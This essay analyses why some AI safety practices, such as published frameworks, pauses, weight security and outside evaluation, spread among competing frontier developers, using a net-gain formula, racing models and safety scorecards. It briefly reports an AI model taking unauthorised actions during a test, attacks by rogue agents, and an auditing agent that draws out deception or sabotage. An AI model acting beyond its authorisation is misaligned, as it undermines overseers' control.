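# Which AI Safety Practices Spread Between Competing Developers and Which Do Not

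## The claim, the developers and the practices in question

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. They compete for customers, staff and investors, and watch what their rivals do about safety. A safety practice is anything a developer does, or refrains from doing, to lower the risk from its models. Some practices have become common across the industry, while others have stayed with one or two companies or been dropped.

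A safety framework is a published policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic, the first company to adopt one, promised in its framework not to train more dangerous models until it had the safeguards for them. It abandoned its binding commitments in version 3.0 of the policy, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. METR's *Published company policies* dates that version to February 2026.

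A common explanation for this pattern is that cheap practices spread, and so do visible and admired ones, because a company that lacks them looks bad beside its rivals. On this account, practices do not spread if they are expensive, invisible to outsiders or a threat to revenue. The usual examples are strict security, pauses in training and the withholding of capable models.

Each part of the claim could turn out to be false. If rivals ignored a cheap precaution for years, that would suggest that low cost is not enough for a practice to spread. If a practice was widely praised but not copied, that would be evidence against the influence of visibility and admiration. And if several developers fully adopted strict security or held back a profitable model without being legally required to, the pessimism about costly practices would be wrong. Cost has to be estimated independently of whether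 the practice spread, for example from engineers' time or delayed sales, because calling a practice cheap on the grounds that it spread would make the claim impossible to refute.

The pessimistic part of the claim also groups together obstacles that may need different remedies. Protecting a company's servers is expensive and mostly hidden from outsiders, while withholding a finished model costs revenue and is publicly visible. Publicity might fix the problem if only the hidden practices fail to spread, but it will not do much if the visible and expensive ones fail to spread too.

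### The race to the top and Adler's objection

Anthropic is the best-known source of the hope that competition can spread safety. The phrase "race to the top", meaning competition in which each developer gains by being at least as safe as its rivals, does not appear in the company's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), but most of the idea does. In that essay, Anthropic warned that competitive races could lead corporations or nations to deploy untrustworthy systems. It argued that safety research needs the largest models, because some dangers may arise only near human-level ability and some safety methods work only at scale, and that at least one cautious developer therefore has to stay close to the frontier. It also announced plans for "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain capability only if safety standards could be met, with an independent organisation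 to evaluate them. Because outsiders can read such commitments, rivals can copy them.

The phrase "race to the top" came six months later, when Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorts models into safety levels, loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous organisms, and requires stricter safeguards at each level. A company whose models outgrow its safeguards has to pause, so safety research becomes the way to unlock further training. Anthropic hoped the policy would create a race to the top "if adopted as a standard across frontier labs". The hope depends heavily on that condition, because the company that solves its safety problems soonest gets ahead if every rival follows the rule, but a company that follows it alone falls behind when it pauses. The 2023 argument describes what competition would do after the rule had spread, but doesn't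 explain why rivals would adopt it. The introduction to *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* extended the hope to governments, with companies and countries building on each other's frameworks.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, has since offered a reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. After a few such messages, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He names no practice, gives no figures and has an obvious stake in the story, so his account is testimony more than evidence. But recruits, customers and journalists can reward only what they know about, so the account implies that visible practices are more likely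 to spread, which can be tested. It does not show how much a rival will give up to win them over.

Amodei grants that the opposite force is also "very real": a race to the bottom in which each developer gains by dropping precautions its rivals lack. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a formal model of this race, in which each firm shifts resources from safety to speed as more firms enter. Amodei also concedes a tension in his own strategy, because a leading company does more to raise the others' safety standards, but its lead accelerates the whole field.

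Steven Adler, who previously led dangerous-capability testing for OpenAI according to his Lawfare author page, published the most direct objection, "Don't rely on a 'race to the top'", in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI* in April 2025. He grants that competition improves some things. When customers complain that a model is untrustworthy, its developer hurries to fix it, and once one company has a fix, the others need one quickly. But he argues that pressure to be safer does not make every developer safe enough. He calls getting all relevant developers to adopt safe enough practices the "adoption problem", and illustrates its difficulty with Meta, which published its framework 17 months after Anthropic did.

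The important words here are "all" and "enough". Competition could raise the industry's average safety standard and still leave one capable developer behind, and one may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Even if every developer copied its peers' best practices, those practices might not be good enough. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) estimated that a company combining every leading practice of its peers would score only 54% on the paper's criteria.

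AEI's *AI Has Been a Race to the Bottom Towards Alignment*, from April 2026, takes a more optimistic view of the same forces. It argues that the rush to release models has created strong incentives to build better tools for alignment, which means making models behave as their developers intend. Its example is Petri, an auditing agent that leads another model through realistic conversations to draw out deception or sabotage, after which a separate model scores the result. The argument seems right for faults that also make a product worse, but it is less reassuring about dangers that customers rarely encounter, such as stolen models or help with a biological weapon.

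Adler's remedy is to "lift up the floor" with minimum practices for everyone, and he acknowledges that Anthropic does not seem to have claimed that a race to the top would be enough. Amodei's 2026 essay proposes legislation, including risk assessments, testing and limits on the pace of development. The two disagree less about the need for law than about how much to expect from competition without it. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, is harsher. He told Axios, for *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), that the companies had stalled regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

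### The developers and their practices

Anthropic makes the Claude models. It has been a listed company since 19 November 2026, when it completed a share offering that raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has released open-weight models, which anyone may download. xAI is Elon Musk's AI company. Microsoft, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia have safety frameworks too, though AI models are only part of their business. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of such documents, lists Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI and MiniMax in China among the companies that pledged to publish a framework but had not yet done so.

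A framework sets capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each one. In the version METR excerpts, OpenAI's framework has a "High" threshold for biology, which a model reaches if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, where a model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not the company plans a release.

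Developers use dangerous-capability tests to determine whether a model has reached a threshold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, measured how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a benchmark of laboratory biology. Developers usually publish such results in a model report, also known as a system card, when they release the model. After release, misuse filters screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones.

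In outside evaluation, a developer lets others test its models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to US government testing in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). According to NIST (2026), the US standards agency, developers often give government testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so the testers can examine capabilities that filters would otherwise hide. Outside evaluation goes further with embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with some.

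The common explanation implies that the remaining practices will not spread. Weight security protects the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model and remove its safeguards. Restricted release means giving a finished model only to selected users, or to no outside users at all. A pause temporarily stops training or release. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both releasing some models to selected partners first and pausing some training, although Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that "neither is stopping".

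### Adoption, diffusion and their look-alikes

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* defines adoption as the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology, and diffusion as the broader social process through which adoption increases. The same terms apply to safety practices. A developer adopts outside testing when it decides to let in outside testers, and the practice diffuses as it spreads from that developer to others.

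A developer adopts a practice on paper by announcing or publishing it, and in practice by carrying it out at full strength. For pauses, the gap between the two is wide. Eight of the twelve frameworks METR compared contain conditions for halting development, so the pause had spread on paper to most companies with a framework by the end of 2025. It is much harder to tell whether those companies would act on the conditions, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found many commitments too vague to tell whether a company had kept them.

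A company can also technically keep a promise by judging that the condition for acting on it has not been met. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since the alternative was a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building. Model Republic adds that Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls. But outsiders would have had trouble noticing if it had.

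A developer can also do more than its published commitments require. About half a year after Anthropic withdrew its binding promise, it disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). A count of published commitments would not have included this pause.

Even when two companies have really adopted the same practice, that does not show that one copied the other. Copying means that the second company acted because the first one did, but a summit, a public scare or a legal duty can lead both to act. Dubach (2026) argues in *Two Anthropics*, a personal blog post, that the similarity between companies' frameworks does not prove that Anthropic raised its rivals' standards, because shared regulatory pressure could also explain it.

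The dates partly support Dubach. At the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on AI safety in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies, and the number had risen to twelve by December 2025, so most of the growth came after the pledge. Meta's framework, which Adler gives as an example of slow imitation, appeared nine months after the summit and may not have been imitation.

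Since then, the law has made the record even harder to interpret. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers, among other things, thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, so a new framework from a company under either obligation is weak evidence about the effects of competition.

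A company's example may also spread through the law, though. Anthropic hoped in 2023 that its policy would inspire policymakers as well as other companies, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes its approach to governance as "exportable". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) begins with recommendations for the whole industry. If legislators drew their thresholds from published frameworks, Anthropic's example did spread through statute. That would vindicate part of Amodei's theory, which includes better public oversight among its aims, but it would not show that market pressure can also spread safety practices.

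Joint promises are easier to classify because when companies sign together, there is no leader for the others to follow. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight in September 2026. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia at the meeting and notes that the White House was considering whether to make the voluntary commitments binding.

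It is harder to tell whether the pauses of 2026 spread by imitation. Anthropic was the second leading developer to reveal one, after OpenAI. That looks like the spread of a costly practice, which would count against the pessimistic part of the claim. But Anthropic's pause followed two incidents reported in late July, in one of which its own model had taken unauthorised actions during a test, and Nolan places both companies' pauses amid concern over attacks by rogue AI agents. Anthropic would probably have acted the same way whether it was copying OpenAI or responding to the same concern. A later delay may make it easier to separate these explanations. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks, and Ortutay reports him as saying that no specific security incident or concern had prompted the decision. If a rival now delayed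 a model of its own, without an accident or government order behind the decision, it would be hard to explain that as anything but copying.

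## When a rival gains by copying a safety practice

A developer that sees a rival adopt a safety practice has to decide whether to follow. If it does, customers, recruits and journalists may think better of it, and it may avoid some accidents. But the practice takes money and staff time, and rivals that do without it may win some of the developer's business. A rough formula for the decision is:

net gain = v·r + a − c − (1 − q)·k

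In this formula, r is the reward the developer would earn if outsiders could see the whole practice, and v is the share of the practice they can see, from 0 to 1. The losses the developer itself avoids, such as lawsuits or stolen models, are a, and the direct cost is c. The business it would lose if no relevant rival adopted the practice is k, and q is the share of those rivals that do adopt it. A purely self-interested developer adopts the practice if the net gain is above zero. The formula is an illustration, and the examples below use invented numbers.

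The term *a* leaves out harm to everyone else. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many harms from AI fall on third parties. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out that a company cannot lose more than it can pay, so it may give too little weight to the worst outcomes. If an accident destroyed a company and did a hundred times as much damage elsewhere, only the company's own loss would count towards *a*.

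A developer's own losses from ordinary faults can give it a strong motive to invest in safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. An agency suffers if its chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, so it has a reason to make its version safer. Competition generally led these businesses to invest more in safety than would have maximised the industry's profits. The supplier could still invest too little, because it did not collect the full value of its safety work. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, so the result supports AEI's optimism only for ordinary faults.

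### Four invented cases

| Practice | v | r | a | c | k | Net gain if no rival adopts | Net gain if all rivals adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | 1 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 1 | +7 | +8 |
| Outside evaluation, mostly hidden | 0.2 | 20 | 2 | 6 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Outside evaluation, mostly visible | 0.8 | 20 | 2 | 6 | 2 | +10 | +12 |
| Strict security, fully visible | 1 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 10 | −15 | −5 |
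| Pause | 1 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 60 | −40 | +20 |

A practice like the published framework spreads without outside help because it is worth adopting even for the first company to try it. Anyone can read the framework, it takes little work to write, and few customers leave because of it.

A developer loses money on outside evaluation when outsiders can see only a fifth of it, breaks even when they can see 30% (v = 0.3), and makes money when they can see four-fifths. Whether rivals join makes little difference, because even if all of them did, the developer would only break even on the version that is one-fifth visible. Visibility matters more, and a developer could increase it by, for example, letting its evaluators publish their findings.

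Strict security leaves the developer 5 worse off even with full visibility (v = 1) and every rival taking part. Full visibility is a generous assumption, because a company that described its defences in detail would help attackers. A subsidy of just over 5 would make strict security worthwhile if all the rivals joined, but a company acting alone would need more than 15. A legal mandate could bring in the rivals, but it would also need a penalty of more than 5 for companies that ignored it. In Tsoy's model, mandatory minimum safety levels raise investment in safety, but strict ones cut profits and might slow the adoption of AI or drive the model supplier out of the market.

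The pause has a direct cost of only 5, less than that of outside evaluation, but it is still by far the worst choice for a company acting alone. Nearly all of the loss comes from k, the business that goes to rivals during the pause. If every rival paused too, pausing would be worth +20. It breaks even when two-thirds of them join, so a pause needs coordination.

A practice spreads unaided if a developer gains overall from adopting it alone at its current visibility. If adopting it alone would bring a net gain only with more visibility, the practice needs that visibility to spread. If adopting it alone would bring a net loss even at full visibility, but a net gain once enough rivals joined, it needs coordination. If it would bring a net loss even with full visibility and every rival taking part, it needs a mandate or a subsidy.

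In these examples, an agreement among companies would make the pause viable, but strict security would still be unprofitable. The actual costs could put either practice in a different class.

### Prisoner's dilemmas and assurance games

Suppose only two developers matter. With the numbers above, each gains 20 if both pause, and a developer that pauses alone loses 40. Each therefore wants to pause if the other will and to carry on if the other won't. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. It is stable for both to pause or for neither to, so both developers may carry on even though they would prefer that both paused.

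A prisoner's dilemma is harder to escape, because each side does better by refusing restraint whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that both show restraint than that neither does.

The pause comes out as an assurance game partly because the formula omits the customers a developer could take from its rival by training while the rival paused. If the holdout gained 10 this way, pausing together would still be the better choice, but a developer would have to be more than 80% sure that its rival would pause, rather than two-thirds, before pausing itself. If the holdout gained more than 20, holding out would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the pause would become a prisoner's dilemma. The lone pauser loses 60 in business, and much of that would presumably go to the rival, so a gain above 20 is easy to imagine. A promise to pause together would then not be enough,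 and the companies would need some way to punish whoever broke it.

With the numbers in the table, both developers would rather that neither adopted strict security, so their situation is not quite a prisoner's dilemma. It becomes one if each company also benefits enough from the other's security, perhaps because criminals could use a model stolen from one company to attack the other. If that benefit is worth 8, joint adoption would leave each developer 3 better off, but each would do better still if only its rival adopted strict security. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma have a reason to ask for a law that binds all of them, whereas companies that lose even when everyone complies have a reason to lobby against it.

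Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make a company more likely to cooperate on safety: it trusts the others to do the same, joint restraint is worth more to it, it loses less if it cooperates and the others don't, it gains less by exploiting their restraint, and it expects a worse outcome if nobody cooperates. In the formula, trust is a belief about q, and k is the loss from cooperating when the others don't. The formula has no term for the gain from exploiting others' restraint, which Askell and colleagues argue is larger when the leading companies are close together.

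Askell and colleagues note that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but some changes solve only the stag hunt. They are also more hopeful about races with many rounds, because a company can build trust early and has to fear retaliation later. But retaliation works only if companies can tell when someone has broken the agreement, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that when an agreement is unclear, there may be no clear violation to respond to. The vague wording of many safety frameworks creates the same problem.

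*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race to artificial general intelligence is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing increases the racer's own risks and makes opponents more likely to race, so racing is in no one's self-interest. If that is right, the formula is too pessimistic because it treats q as fixed. A developer that slowed down would lead some rivals to slow down too, and it should count their restraint as part of the benefit of slowing down.

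### The racing models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of a race to the bottom, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the losers, where e stands for enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

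When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(e·n), or full safety if that figure is above 1. Here e is the enmity between teams, and μ is how much skill counts relative to cutting precautions. With μ = 1 and maximum enmity (e = 1), two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose one fifth, which raises the chance to 80%. In the two-team case, halving the enmity removes the risk. A higher μ also makes the race safer, because a team gains less by cutting precautions.

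More surprisingly, information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, μ = 1 and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% when neither team knows either team's capability, and about 67% whether each team knows only its own or both are public. When capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows, which is very little in a close race.

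That concerns information about capabilities, whereas v measures how much outsiders know about safety practices, so it is not an argument against openness about safety. The teams in the model also choose only once, so none of them can see a rival slow down and do the same. The model also assumes a finishing line, but Askell and colleagues suggest that AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead. They also caution that the first company to market does not always have an advantage. Companies have less reason to cut corners when being first brings no advantage.

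*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can react to each other and can each stop development permanently. Once the risk is high enough compared with the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If they can observe each other perfectly, both stop, because each knows that its rival will see it stop and then want to stop too. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may keep going until disaster is certain. But when the firms trust each other only moderately, faster detection can ruin an arrangement in which both would have stopped at once, because it tempts each firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped.

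Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing by both firms is no longer stable, and they can keep to the pace of safety research ("pacing"). At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and pacing are stable, as in an assurance game.

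The intermediate range of risk runs from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety research as a share of the maximum speed of development, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The width of the range is (1 − g)β, so the more a firm loses from its rival's progress, the wider the range of risks at which it needs assurance about the rival. With g = 1/2, α = 2 and β = 1, the range runs from 0.5 to 1. At a risk level of 0.9, a leading firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. This difference of less than 2% is enough to keep the race going, even though both firms would be better off pacing.

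Secrecy makes pacing harder because firms may develop models internally for some time before releasing them, so one firm could build a lead before its rival noticed. In the intermediate range, pacing can last only if the rival would notice soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by tracking internal progress. This reverses the lesson of the 2013 model, where teams choose only once and so cannot use knowledge of a rival's capability to respond quickly to a broken promise.

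It is less clear that a large enough danger would stop the race without an agreement. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), even an enormous shared catastrophe may fail to deter competitors if second place is worth very little. The disagreement seems to depend on how much safety a company can gain by slowing down alone. In the 2026 model, the leading firm determines the risk, so it gains at least a period of safety by slowing down. A company that is level with a rival that will continue anyway gains much less from slowing down.

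Some experimental evidence suggests that people in a race respond more to each other than to the danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which about 170 pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%. They were more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so. Players who had fallen behind also tended to choose it, although that effect was less consistent across the statistical models. These patterns came from exploratory analysis after the planned hypotheses had failed, and the participants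 were not running companies, so the experiment only modestly supports the idea that rivals' conduct matters more than risk.

### Effort goes to what outsiders can measure

So far we have considered each practice separately, but a real company has to divide its engineers, researchers and managers among them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks. One of its examples is the proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and communication, because standardised tests do not measure them.

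Their first formal result is about a home contractor whose client can measure some things, such as whether the work finishes on time, but not others, such as attention to detail. The contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and does not mind how that work is divided between tasks. If the client offers even a small bonus for punctuality, each hour spent on details costs the contractor money, so the contractor spends no time on them. If a careless job is worthless to the client, the best contract is a fixed payment with no bonus.

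Outsiders can see whether a developer has published a framework more easily than they can see much of the work of securing model weights. If the same people do both, a bigger public reward for frameworks could draw their effort away from security and make it worse. The problem can also arise within a single practice. Outsiders can reward a company for drafting pause conditions more easily than for being ready to act on them, which would help explain the gap between adoption on paper and in practice.

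The contractor result is extreme because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on the other. They also show that rewarding a measurable task becomes more attractive when doing that task makes the unmeasured one easier. Some safety work is probably like this, since a company that develops good dangerous-capability tests for its public reports can use the same tests to decide which models need tighter security.

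Their analysis also suggests that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. For a developer, this might mean a security team with its own budget and no duty to produce public reports. When performance is hard to measure, an employer can also restrict competing activities instead of offering rewards. A fixed wage isn't really an option here, though, because nobody sets a developer's incentives the way an employer sets pay, and customers, recruits and journalists each reward what they happen to notice.

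### Where the formula could mislead

The formula describes a company that cares only about itself. Askell and colleagues use a similar assumption but call it a kind of worst case, because companies consist of people who care about what their products do, and such motives will rarely work against safety. They also warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling. Sincere concern for others could close a small gap. If a developer's leaders valued the protection of other people at more than 5, they would adopt strict security once every rival had, but they would have to value it at more than 40 to pause alone.

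Public statements are weak evidence of how large such motives are. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, opens with remarks from January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Leaders willing to pause together would say these things, but so would leaders in a prisoner's dilemma, who would each be tempted to carry on once the others had stopped.

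Employees can change the calculation because they see much more than the public does. Suppose that half of the reward for outside evaluation comes from employees who can see all of it, while everyone else still sees only a fifth. The reward the company receives rises from 4 to 12, and its net gain from −2 to +6. A practice hidden from the public may therefore spread if employees care about it, which fits Amodei's story about recruits. Employees can also press for coordination. Fudenberg and Koh cite a July 2026 statement on pacing the frontier from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. But signing a statement is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and employees who own shares in the company would bear part of the cost of a pause.

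Nobody knows the true value of a, and for catastrophic risks the estimates could differ enormously. A developer that put its own avoided losses from a pause above 50, rather than at the 10 assumed in the example, would pause alone. One that put them at zero would wait until five-sixths of its rivals had joined. The least worried company is therefore the most likely to hold out. Askell and colleagues observe that differences in perceived risk can also make cautious companies less willing to cooperate, because they expect the incautious ones to get ahead. Karnofsky's remark about the pressure to declare that a system lacks dangerous capabilities suggests that having a lot of business at stake (a large k) can lower a company's estimate of a.

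Costs also change. If strict security became cheaper and c fell from 20 to 10, a company adopting it alone would still lose 5 but would gain 5 if every rival joined, so the practice would need coordination but no longer a mandate. At c = 4, visibility alone would be enough. Later adopters may reach these lower costs first, since they can learn from the pioneer's mistakes and perhaps use its tools. But the business at stake can increase as the industry grows. If k for the pause doubled to 120, the share of rivals that had to join would rise from two-thirds to five-sixths, even though the pause cost no more to carry out.

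## Which practices have been adopted, and how well

Testing whether safety practices spread as the formula predicts requires knowing which companies have adopted which practices. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed count. In 2023 the White House persuaded fifteen AI companies to sign eight commitments on safety, security and public trust, and Apple signed the following year. The sixteen companies range from frontier developers such as OpenAI and Google to sellers of business software such as Adobe and Salesforce.

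Wang and colleagues broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024, and two of them separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. A company earned a point only if its publications showed that it met the indicator. The scorers agreed on about three-quarters of the pairs, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Vague promises caused much of the disagreement, since it is hard to decide, for example, what counts as "advancing privacy".

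The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI met 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%, while Apple came last with 13%.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | 14 companies got full marks, some because they make neither |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 describe their models' capabilities, 5 report safety evaluations |
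| Research on risks to society | 55% | 12 do safety research, 2 show that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Information sharing | 53% | All 16 belong to a forum, 2 share non-public information with government |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find faults) | 35% | 8 use outside red-teamers, 2 cover every risk the commitment lists |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | None met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI |
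| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 23% or 17% | 10 or 11 companies scored zero |

Weight security ranks last in the paper, whether its average is 22.9% or 17%. The paper gives both figures because it scores Palantir, a data-analysis company, inconsistently. Palantir has full marks in the score tables, which produces the 22.9% average. The text lists it among eleven companies with zero, which fits the 17% in the abstract.

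The top score, for watermarking, is also inflated, because companies that make no audio or images met that commitment automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Six of those eight sit on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which maintains a common standard for recording where media came from. A joint standard saves each company from inventing its own method, so this practice may have spread more through cooperation than through rivalry.

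Public reporting is a better test of whether visibility leads companies to adopt a practice. All sixteen companies describe what their models can do, but only five report the results of safety evaluations. Anyone can read either kind of report, and a company that has already run the tests can publish the results for little extra money. But describing capabilities also advertises a model, and Wang and colleagues say that market forces clearly encourage it. Safety results may embarrass the company, so visibility gives it a reason to act only if it expects to look good.

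The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Members may learn from each other, and the forum publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. But the commitments also suit its members better, because some of the other signatories develop few models and have few weights to protect.

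### Frameworks and the 17-month lag

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed three months later, in December 2023, and Google DeepMind after eight months, in May 2024. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic. xAI released a draft that month and a full version in August 2025, 23 months after Anthropic's.

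The frameworks share a date because the companies that signed the Seoul pledge had promised to publish them before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are more likely to have imitated another developer, since both published before the pledge, although Google DeepMind did so only days before the Seoul meeting.

The deadline did not lead every signatory to adopt a framework. Ten of the sixteen original signatories are among the twelve companies with frameworks that METR listed in December 2025. The other six are Mistral, Zhipu (now called Z.ai), IBM, Inflection, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute.

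METR also compared the contents of the twelve frameworks. All of them describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release and nine specify when evaluations will happen. Only seven include a commitment to test hard enough to bring out a model's full abilities.

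Weight security is the standard example of an expensive, hidden practice, yet it is among the most common written commitments. A company can promise to protect its weights without spending much until somebody checks. The frameworks' coverage of threats is more uneven. According to METR's summary, eleven of the twelve frameworks cover chemical or biological weapons, but only six include AI that automates AI research. A company can copy the form of a rival's framework and still omit a danger that the rival takes seriously.

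Later frameworks also seem weaker. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, expert reviewers gave Anthropic's framework a B−, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C− and xAI's a D. The five companies first published their frameworks in that same order. If later adopters had mainly learned from the pioneers, their frameworks should have scored at least as well. With only five companies, the pattern could be chance, or the companies that cared most may have published first and written more.

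The reviewers found that thresholds were rarely quantitative, so outsiders cannot easily tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. They also criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders override its Safety Advisory Group, and xAI for not defining who makes the decisions. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in June 2026, 33 months after Anthropic introduced one.

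### What the scorecards show over time

The Future of Life Institute's index covers much more than frameworks. For the 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six domains, using evidence on 37 indicators gathered up to 3 June. The institute also surveyed all nine companies, and five responded. Reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators. The overall score is the average of the domain scores on the American scale, from 0 for an F to 4 for an A. The table below adds scores from the July edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2025) and from the December edition.

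| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |

In a race to the top, lower-scoring developers should move closer to the leader. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all moved closer to Anthropic over the year. Meta's gap shrank from 1.58 points to 1.34, and at that rate it would need more than five years to catch up. xAI's gap grew from 1.41 points to 2.01. Anthropic's score, the highest, hardly changed.

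These scores are noisy. DeepSeek's score almost tripled in five months and then lost most of that gain, and the indicators changed between editions. Changes of a tenth of a point or less among the leaders are probably not meaningful.

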